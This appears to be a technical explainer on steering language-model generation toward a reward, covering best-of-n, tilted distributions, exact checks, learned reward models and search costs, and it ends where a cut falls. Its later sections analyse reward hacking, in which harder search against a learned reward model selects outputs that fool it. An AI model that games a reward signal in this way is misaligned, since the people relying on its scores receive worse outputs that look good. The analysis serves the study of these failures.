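# Steering generation toward a reward: exact checks, learned reward models and over-optimisation

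## What does it mean to steer a model toward a reward?

A generative model produces text, code, images or other material by random sampling. A language model builds an answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one and appends it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, so for a given prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs. The base model is the model before any steering. Papers also call it the reference model, and it has often had some fine-tuning already.

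Steering means changing that distribution during generation so that outputs with a higher score, or reward, are more likely. A program can compute the reward from a fixed rule, for instance by running code against tests, or a second neural network can predict it. The base model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Researchers call this inference-time alignment when the goal is good behaviour and test-time scaling when the goal is solving harder problems, but the methods are largely the same.

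Reinforcement learning pursues the same goal by changing the model's weights. Manning's *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, a publisher's overview of a textbook chapter, describes the loop for problems with checkable answers: sample several answers, adjust the weights toward the ones that pass the check, and repeat, often many times on the same problems. The trained model then needs no extra computation to answer later prompts in the new way. Steering needs extra computation for every prompt, since picking the best of a hundred answers means generating all hundred. But it needs no training run, and a developer can change the reward quickly. For that reason, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) presents steering as a lightweight alternative or complement to reinforcement learning.

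In both cases the reward in use may differ from the quality somebody wants, and most of what can go wrong with steering results from that difference. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which the method can compute, from the true reward, which is often hidden.

### Best-of-n and the distance from the base model

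The simplest way to steer is best-of-n, which draws n outputs independently from the base model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is just the base model. The method is crude but hard to beat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which best-of-n gained more than reinforcement learning for a given departure from the base model.

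They also give its exact distribution. Suppose no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than output y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. So best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ.

To say how far this new distribution has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of output y and q(y) for its probability after steering. Then

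KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely steering has made an output, taken over many outputs drawn from the steered distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so if every output the steered model produces had become about 2.7 times more likely, the divergence would be about one nat. Swapping the two distributions, to get KL(p‖q), generally gives a different number. People want the divergence to be small because a model that has changed very little has presumably kept most of its abilities.

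The usual formula for the distance between best-of-n and the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n. It gives about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1000, so it grows much more slowly than n. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n is, best-of-n can at most return the good output every time, which puts it log 2 (about 0.7 nats) from the base model, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so unlikely that n samples will rarely contain a repeat, which is common for long answers but not for short ones.

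### The tilted distribution

Best-of-n is a procedure. One can also start from the goal and ask which distribution would be ideal. The usual goal is to maximise

(average reward under q) − β · KL(q‖p),

where β, a positive number, sets the price of moving away from the base model. The answer has a closed form:

q*(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The tilted distribution multiplies each output's base probability p(y) by exp(r(y)/β), a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward r(y). It then divides by Z, the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one.

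No distribution does better than q*. Substituting the definition of q* into KL(q‖q*) and rearranging shows that the goal equals β · log Z − β · KL(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*.

A large β makes movement expensive and leaves the base model almost untouched. As β falls toward zero, the probability piles up on the highest-scoring output among those the base model can produce at all. An output with p(y) = 0 stays at zero whatever its reward. (Wang and colleagues write the formula with β multiplying the reward, so in their paper a large β means strong steering.)

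### Three outputs, worked through

Suppose a user asks for a short program and the base model has only three possible outputs. Output A is broken and has reward 0. Output B works but is slow, and has reward 1. Output C is correct and fast, and has reward 2. The base model produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

At β = 1 the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to Z = 1.75, and dividing by Z gives the probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Other values of β work the same way:

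| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

As β falls, the probability of the mediocre program B first rises as A loses probability, then falls as probability shifts to C. The early gains in reward also require less divergence from the original model. Going from no steering to β = 1 adds 0.46 to the average reward and a quarter of a nat to the KL divergence, whereas the last row adds about as much reward but nearly one and a half nats.

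Best-of-4 on the same prompt returns A with probability 0.24, B with 0.57 and C with 0.19. No value of β produces these probabilities. The average reward is 0.95 at a distance of 0.46 nats (the old formula gives 0.64). A tilted distribution with the same average reward would have moved only 0.40 nats, so best-of-4 moves slightly further than necessary for that reward. Wang and colleagues report in their review of earlier theory that, under simplifying assumptions, the two distributions approach each other as n grows, but for finite n best-of-n need not resemble the tilted distribution.

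### Sampling from the tilted distribution

Z is easy to compute for three outputs but infeasible for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Khalaf and colleagues point out that sampling even one next token from the tilted distribution would require summing over every continuation of the text so far.

Rejection sampling avoids computing Z. It draws an output from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward. If the output is rejected, it draws again. The accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example with β = 1, it accepts A about 14% of the time, B 37% and C always, and needs about four draws on average per accepted output. At β = 0.25 it needs about eighteen. For a real prompt, the best output might have a probability of one in a billion, and the number of draws needed grows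 accordingly. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which applies the same acceptance rule at each step of generation, notes that strong steering makes the method computationally infeasible.

Soft best-of-n is a compromise that takes less compute. It draws n outputs, as before, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its KL gap from the tilted distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

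In work on language models, "rejection sampling" often means sampling many answers, keeping those with the best scores, and fine-tuning the model on them. Unlike best-of-n, this changes the model's weights. The name is borrowed from a statistical method, which causes some confusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers both uses.

### Where the reward comes from

The formulas above are mathematically valid for any function r, whether it is a proof checker or a coin toss, so the quality of the result depends on the source of the score.

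A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. It returns 1 if the whole proof holds and 0 if it does not. Apart from bugs in the checker, it will not accept an invalid proof. It cannot detect a bad translation, though. If the formal statement differs from the intended theorem, the checker will still accept a valid proof of that statement.

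Exact answer match is simpler. A program extracts the final answer from the output, for example whatever follows "The answer is", and compares it with a stored solution. It can reject a right answer in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. It can also accept a right answer reached through faulty reasoning, which language models do produce. More fundamentally, someone must already have the solution, so the check works for training and benchmarks but can't guide the search for an answer to a new problem.

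Unit tests need no stored solution, only a set of inputs with known correct behaviour. The program runs on each input, and the reward is 1 if it passes every test, or a fraction if it passes some and the designer allows partial credit. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. A wrong output that the check accepts is called a false positive. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, add that most of these programmed rewards arrive only at the end of the output and don't show where a failed attempt went wrong.

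For many tasks no such program exists. Nobody can write a rule that computes whether a condolence letter is tactful. The standard substitute is a learned reward model, usually a language model in which a layer with a single number as its output replaces the layer that predicts the next token. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that

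P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. For each marked pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the preferred answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the weights barely change. If it scores that answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is strong. Only differences enter the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't affect steering, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the best-of-n choice nor the tilted distribution.

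A learned reward model uses a limited sample to estimate what annotators would prefer, which is itself only a proxy for what is good. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, stress how small that sample is compared with the number of possible outputs. That number is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output's length, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token answers. Nearly every output the model scores is therefore one it never saw in training, and a slight rewording can change the score considerably. Liu and colleagues find that accuracy can also drop when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, warn that choosing from more candidates (a larger n) can amplify errors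 in the score. With enough optimisation, the true reward falls while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

A process reward model is a learned reward model that scores the separate steps of an unfinished output. Some of these models learn from human labels to predict whether a step is correct. Others predict whether a step is promising. To train them, developers have a model finish the solution many times from that step and record how often it reaches the right answer. This second kind estimates the value function, which is the expected final reward if the base model completes the output. The estimate can be low for a correct step that leads into algebra the model cannot finish, and high for a wrong step if later attempts happen to reach the right answer anyway. Pan and colleagues also describe models that score each step in isolation and give high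 scores to tidy work built on an early mistake.

The last common source is a language model acting as judge. The developer prompts it to grade an answer or choose between two, often with a list of criteria, and a program extracts the verdict from its reply. This may need no training, and the written reasons help a human see why an answer lost. But the judge can be wrong about the facts, and it has biases unrelated to quality. Pan and colleagues list position bias, in which the verdict depends on which answer comes first, and self-preference, in which a model favours its own outputs. An answer can also satisfy every criterion on a list that omits something important.

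### Programmed or learned, exact or approximate

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes from a fixed rule. The fixed rule doesn't guarantee that the score is correct, though people often speak as if it did. Code can pass every test in a suite and still be wrong, so Manning's overview overstates what unit tests show when it says that they and answer matching give "definitive correctness signals".

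A reward is programmed if somebody wrote the rule down, and learned if training fitted it to examples. Whether it is exact or approximate depends on its errors. An exact check accepts an output only if the output is correct. A proof checker with a faithful statement of the theorem is programmed and exact. A test suite with gaps is also programmed and repeatable, but it is an incomplete check and therefore approximate. A rule that rewards essays for their length is programmed too, but it barely approximates their quality.

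Whether a check is exact also depends on what one wants to measure. Answer match can be an exact check for a quiz, where only the final number has to be right, but it is incomplete for a tutor because it can be a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound.

In practice, all learned rewards are approximate. A neural network could in principle judge every output of some narrow task correctly, but a high score on a test set does not show that it does, and confirming its judgement of each new output would require another check.

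## Why can search keep improving when the reward is an exact check?

If a check accepts only correct outputs, and accepts all of them, a search that uses it can fail in just one way: none of the samples is correct. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is correct, which is the model's coverage of the problem, is therefore

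1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.01, this gives a 9.6% chance of finding a correct answer with 10 samples, 63.4% with 100 and 99.996% with 1,000. The chance with 100 samples is well below 100% because a batch that size contains one correct answer only on average, so some batches contain two or three and others none.

With an exact check, coverage is also the chance of returning a correct output. The program checks each sample and returns one that passes. An extra sample can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse, so more computing may be wasted but can't make the answer worse. A fallible score gives no such protection, because a wrong answer that arrives later with a higher score can displace a correct one. (If the check rejects some correct outputs, the formula still works, with p as the probability of a correct output that also passes.)

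The tilted distribution from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, then as β falls toward zero, the wrong outputs lose all their probability and each correct output becomes 1/p times as likely as under the base model. The KL divergence from the base model rises toward a limit of log(1/p), or 4.6 nats for p = 0.01. Stronger steering cannot exploit the reward any further, because no output scores above 1.

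Coverage rises more slowly across a set of problems than on a single problem. Take three problems that the model solves with probability 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 per sample. Average coverage is 22% with 10 samples, 55% with 1,000 and 88% with 100,000. Each hundredfold increase in samples adds about 33 percentage points because it makes one more problem likely to be solved.

### Repeated sampling in 2024

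Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this on five tasks in *Large Language Monkeys*. GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH contain mathematics word problems with stored answers. MiniF2F-MATH requires formal proofs that Lean can check. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems with hidden test cases. SWE-bench Lite contains real bug reports from GitHub, and the model must fix each bug so that the project's unit tests pass. The researchers drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange with software tools.

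| Model | Task | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

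Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, as in the example with three problems. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite beat the best single-attempt result at the time, which was 43%. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

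These figures assume that something picks out the correct sample. Lean does this for the formal proofs, and the tests do it for code, with some errors. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave different results on the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Coverage on the word problems depends on the stored answers, so it is only an upper limit on what a user without them could get.

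To see how much of that limit was reachable, they tried three ways of choosing an answer without the key: the most common answer, the answer that a learned reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by more than 15 percentage points between 100 and 10,000 samples, while the largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting stalls because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples will never be the most common. The reward model could in principle have given that one sample the top score, but it usually didn't.

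Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions to GSM8K problems that ended in the accepted answer, and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90%, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved. So the Llama models' rare correct answers were probably not mostly lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning, which no reward model could have recognised. The 57% that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, scored on MATH probably does include many lucky guesses, because many of the answers are small whole numbers.

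These scores are now out of date. Developers have since moved much of this search into training. Models such as DeepSeek R1 learned by reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards, and they try, check and revise within one long answer. The systems of 2026 prove theorems that were open for decades. The plateau at about 100 samples was measured with one reward model of 8 billion parameters, and a better one could keep improving results beyond that point. The coverage formula still applies, and search still needs a way to recognise a rare success.

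### Verification against imitation

A developer who cannot score outputs can still collect good solutions and train the model to imitate them. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that imitation makes worse use of a growing compute budget than learning from scores.

In this setting, the model may write up to H tokens per problem. Its reward is 0 at each token until it reaches a correct solution and 1 at each token from then on, so an earlier solution gives a higher total reward. The imitation method receives n correct solutions from an expert that stays fairly close to the base model. The verification method instead receives n of the base model's own attempts with their rewards.

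Setlur and colleagues prove that, with a token budget of H and n training examples, imitation can fall short of the expert by order H/√n. A simple verification method falls short by at most order H/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. When H and n are both 10,000, these expressions equal 100 for imitation and 1 for verification. If n grows in proportion to H, the imitation shortfall can grow as √H, while the bound for verification stays constant.

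Correct solutions differ in quality. One may take 300 tokens and another 900 because it includes two dead ends. A model trained to imitate both has no label marking the shorter one as better, so it uses its data to learn to reproduce both.

The proof assumes that the base model's solutions to the same problem vary widely in how fast they reach the answer, which Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity. It also assumes that the model has a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average, which they call anti-concentration. Anti-concentration is a form of coverage, so labels can only help a model find good solutions that it already produces now and then. The bound on imitation is a worst case. Every imitation method copies at least one expert this badly, but it may copy others well.

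Experiments on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters fit the theory. Best-of-n with a trained verifier used test-time compute about eight times as efficiently as imitating solutions that contained revisions. When Setlur and colleagues grouped the problems by heterogeneity, imitation did better by 2.1 percentage points on the most uniform group and worse by 2.6 and 4.7 points on the other two.

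"Verification" here includes learned verifiers, so the result does not prove that exact checks are necessary. The method in the theorem trains a verifier, then guards against its errors by optimising for the most pessimistic verifier that fits the data. The MATH experiments also select answers with a trained network. The paper supports the claim that some signal of correctness is better than none, but it tests learned verifiers only under mild pressure. In a comparison on problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, the answers had 1,024 tokens and the largest budget was 16,384, enough for sixteen samples. Brown and colleagues also saw gains from selection at that scale, and their gains stalled only with more samples.

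### Program search and machine-checked proofs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for programs. A language model rewrites an earlier program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and a database stores promising programs as starting points for later rewrites. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, class it with methods that don't change the model's weights, so feedback changes only which programs the model sees next. Because each attempt builds on earlier ones, the attempts aren't independent and the coverage formula doesn't apply directly. Unlike drawing every sample from scratch, this search can use a good intermediate program to raise the chance of success on the next attempt. As long as the scores are exact, the best score found so far still can't fall.

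Jiang and colleagues go beyond steering by training a small model during the search to suggest changes, while a larger frozen model writes the code. One of their tasks is to write a program that packs irregular pieces as densely as possible in 70 test cases. The evaluator measures the density of the packings the program produces. Their best program scored 91.89 out of 100, against 89.10 for the best human entry. In another task, a solver for a statistical problem had to match a reference solution to within one part in a million before its speed counted. An earlier system's solver for that task failed two of fifteen new cases, an example of a false positive that an incomplete check lets through.

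Formal mathematics has the strictest checks. Lean's reliability depends on a small kernel, the part of the software that does the final checking. de Moura (2026) adds in *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them independently, so they don't have to rely on one program.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well fast algorithms can approximate hard problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. For the rest, OpenAI warned in its release notes that some results "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*,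 2026).

The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. This is weak statistical evidence that Lean checking prevents errors, because over half the released papers had no Lean code and a single mistake could easily have fallen among them by chance. The better argument is that Lean would reject a proof that rests on a wrong sign.

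A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main claim. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds about 38 where the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

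The release also shows more about filtering finished proofs than about searching for them. OpenAI says it will add formalizations as it obtains them, so at least some of the proofs were finished before a computer checked them.

### What still limits the search

An exact check can only select from what the model produces. All eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. After 10,000 failures on one problem, the chance p of success on a single attempt might be zero, or it might be as high as 0.0003, since a model with that success rate would still fail 10,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. The failures alone don't show whether further search could succeed.

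Strong models have the same limit on harder problems. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly one in eleven, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In August 2026 the company had released ten other results with Lean proofs, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent as much on without finding anything. Without that count, the cost per success, including failed attempts, is unknown.

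Checking candidates also takes computing time. If generating a candidate takes time g and checking it takes time c, a search that checks every candidate takes (g + c)/p on average to succeed, where p is the probability that a candidate passes. Matching a number against an answer key takes almost no time, but running a large test suite may take far longer than writing the code.

The remaining problem is that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If a checker could confirm each step before the model moved on, the model would need to sample only 40 steps on average. With only a final check, a proof that goes wrong at step 19 scores the same 0 as one that goes wrong at step 1. Graded scores like packing density help, although Jiang and colleagues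 note that a good strategy can still score badly because of a bug in its implementation. Sequential Monte Carlo and related methods are meant to guide the output before it is finished.

### A learned score can choose what to check

A learned reward model can reduce the number of exact checks a search needs. The search generates candidates, ranks them by the learned score, and runs the exact check on the highest-ranked ones first. It returns only an output that has passed the check, so the learned score doesn't determine whether an output is accepted. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out how to do this with little compute.

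They start from the ideal case, in which the search knows how likely a candidate with score r is to pass. Call that probability h(r). The best policy is then a threshold: check a candidate immediately if h(r) exceeds a number τ, and otherwise discard it and draw another. The threshold solves

c · E[ max(h(r) − τ, 0) ] = τ · g,

where E is the average over the scores of newly generated candidates, and g now includes the cost of scoring. The left side is what the search gains from one more draw, and the right side is what the draw costs, both in the same units. The average total cost of this policy is c/τ.

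Suppose drawing a candidate takes 1 unit of compute, checking one takes 10, and 1% of candidates are correct. Checking every candidate takes 100 draws and 100 checks on average to find a correct one, or 1,100 units. Now suppose a reward model gives a high score to one candidate in ten, and 9% of the high scorers are correct but only about 0.1% of the others. The equation gives τ = 0.045, so the search should check only the high scorers. It then needs about 111 draws and 11 checks, or 222 units. The reward model reduces the total compute by about four-fifths, even though 91% of the candidates it scores highly are incorrect.

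If the learned scores are misleading, the search checks bad candidates first and needs more checks. If the number of checks is fixed, it may reach the limit and return nothing. In either case, it doesn't return a wrong answer, because every answer must pass the exact check regardless of its learned score.

In practice nobody knows h. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds whose budgets roughly double. In each round it generates new candidates, adds them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, ranks the whole pool and checks the top of the list. Easy problems finish in the first rounds, and hard ones get more computation without anyone having to predict their difficulty. ADAP assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It then uses, on average, at most 154 times as much computation as the ideal policy. That factor is too large to be a useful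 estimate in practice, but it holds for every problem the model can solve at all. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a constant factor without some assumption about how scores relate to correctness.

ADAP was tested on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with a check again counted as ten times as much work as a draw. It was compared with a fixed policy, which generates a set number of candidates for every problem and checks a set number of them. Even when those two numbers were chosen in hindsight, a fixed policy that solved everything needed 2.5 times as much work as ADAP in mathematics and 5.1 times as much in programming. With the same average amount of work as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74.4% of trials in mathematics and 88% in programming.

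The ranking was quite imprecise. In mathematics, ADAP generated 274 candidates per problem on average and still had to check 155 of them. The results also cover only problems for which the model had produced at least one correct answer. For 33 of the 60 HMMT problems, none of the 512 samples was correct, so no ranking of them could have helped.

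## Why does searching harder against a learned reward end up choosing worse outputs?

A learned reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, so best-of-n can choose an output because it is good or because its error is large and positive. With more candidates, the chosen output's error tends to be larger. Khalaf and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an item of uncertain value has usually overestimated it and pays too much.

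But the learned reward can overestimate the winning output without making the search choose a worse one. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then, on average, half of any score is true reward and half is error.

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward | Average true reward if one could select on it directly |
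|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows with n, but so does the true reward. The winner's curse alone therefore explains why the chosen output's true reward is lower than its score, but not why the true reward would fall as n grows. For that to happen, outputs with the very highest scores must be worse on average than outputs with somewhat lower scores.

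### How selection reaches rare outputs

Searching harder can easily choose worse outputs because developers train and test a reward model on typical outputs, and the highest scores often belong to untypical ones. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. This is because best-of-n can only return an output that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output in n attempts is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. With n = 10, an output with probability one in 10,000 stays very rare. With n = 10,000, best-of-n will probably draw it, and will return it if it has the highest score.

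In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) attribute over-optimisation to these rare outputs, on which the reward model is more likely to be wrong. Its training data contains few examples like them, and its average error over typical outputs barely reflects its mistakes on rare ones.

Suppose 10% of a base model's outputs are correct, 89.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 0.1% are wrong in a way that fools the reward model. The ordinary wrong outputs score lowest, the correct ones score higher, and the deceptive ones score highest of all. Best-of-n then succeeds if the batch contains at least one correct output and no deceptive one, which has probability

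0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ.

This is 10% for n = 1 and 65% for n = 10. It peaks at about 95% for n = 44, then falls to 37% for n = 1,000 and below 1% for n = 5,000. The reward model is the same throughout, and it's good by the usual standard, because it ranks a random correct output above a random incorrect one 99.9% of the time. A test set of a thousand outputs would contain about one deceptive example.

### The competition between two tails

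Deceptive outputs need not form a separate group. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models problems where every output is either correct or incorrect, and each kind has its own distribution of scores. Best-of-n returns a correct output when the highest-scoring correct output in the batch beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If a single attempt is correct with probability p, a large batch of n attempts contains about np correct outputs and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The highest score of each kind then depends on the upper tail of its distribution, which describes how often that kind of output gets an exceptionally high score.

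Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect outputs are both normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m), so the effect of the standard deviation grows with m while the effect of the mean stays fixed. If σ_w is larger than σ_c, the best-scoring incorrect output will therefore eventually score higher than the best-scoring correct one, even if correct outputs have a higher mean.

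To estimate when, Yano and colleagues ignore p and set the two maxima equal:

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Collecting the square roots gives √(2 log n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and therefore

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With a mean gap of 1 and σ_c = 1, n* is about 2,980 for σ_w = 1.25 and about 7 for σ_w = 1.5. A small error in estimating the difference in spread changes n* greatly, because that difference is squared inside an exponential.

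n* is only a rough crossover scale. It approximates where the two maxima tie, and the best n can be far smaller. If half of all single attempts are correct and σ_w = 1.25, working out the probabilities numerically puts the best n at about 30, where best-of-n is right 74% of the time. At n* ≈ 2,980 accuracy has already dropped to 63%, though it takes about 50,000 samples to fall back to the base model's 50%. For σ_w = 1.5 the best n is about 5, which happens to be close to n*.

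The difference arises because the winner is exactly as likely to be correct as any other output with the same score. In the example with σ_w = 1.25, that likelihood rises with the score until about 2.8, where three-quarters of outputs are correct, and then falls. The best n keeps the winning score near 2.8. At the n where the maxima tie, most winners score well above 2.8.

When correct outputs are rare, incorrect ones get many more draws, so the crossover comes earlier than an estimate that ignores p would suggest. Yano and colleagues also give a version that accounts for p, with np replacing n on one side and n(1 − p) replacing it on the other, which can be solved numerically.

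Their analysis gives four possible curves as n grows. For normal distributions with unequal means and unequal spreads, these are:

| Curve | Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Correct outputs | Correct outputs | Rises toward 100% |
| Delayed improvement | Incorrect outputs | Correct outputs | Falls at first, then rises toward 100% |
| Reward hacking | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Rises at first, then falls toward 0% |
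| Steady decline | Incorrect outputs | Incorrect outputs | Falls toward 0% |

For other distributions, going from n = 1 to n = 2 improves accuracy if a random correct output outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. The limit for large n depends on the tails of the distributions. Reward models are commonly tested by their accuracy on random pairs, which therefore predicts whether selection helps at first but not how accurate it is at large n.

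Even when the chance of choosing a correct output approaches 1 as the number of samples n grows, it does so more slowly than with an exact check, where the chance of failure, (1 − p)ⁿ in the previous section, falls exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues find that if scores are normally distributed, with a wider spread for correct outputs (σ_c) than for wrong ones (σ_w), the chance of failure falls roughly as a power of n, with exponent (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1. If σ_c is 20% larger than σ_w, ten times as many samples reduce the failure rate by a factor of less than three, ignoring slower-changing terms.

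Yano and colleagues tested which case real reward models fall into by scoring samples published by Brown and colleagues with six recent reward models. The data contain 10,000 samples per problem and cover 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. On average, correct outputs had the higher mean score in all 18 reported combinations of reward model, generator and dataset, and incorrect outputs had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, correct outputs had the higher mean in 89% of cases, and in 71% incorrect outputs also had the larger variance, which is the condition for reward hacking under normal distributions.

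The 71% does not mean that best-of-n got worse on 71% of problems. Average accuracy over all problems still rose between 32 and 8,192 samples for the four reward models with full figures. The best of them rose from 33.5% to 39.5%, but its accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the subset where reward hacking occurred. These simulations draw from a fixed pool of 10,000 outputs per problem, so at the largest n the result often depends on the few top-scoring outputs in that pool.

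The variance is also an imperfect guide to the upper tail. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect outputs had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models, so some of the extra variance came from very low scores, which are never selected. On MATH, the scores one reward model gave to incorrect outputs passed a test of fit to a normal distribution for only about 5% of problems. The evidence supports the general idea of competing tails better than it supports the formula for n*.

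### How often can the curve turn?

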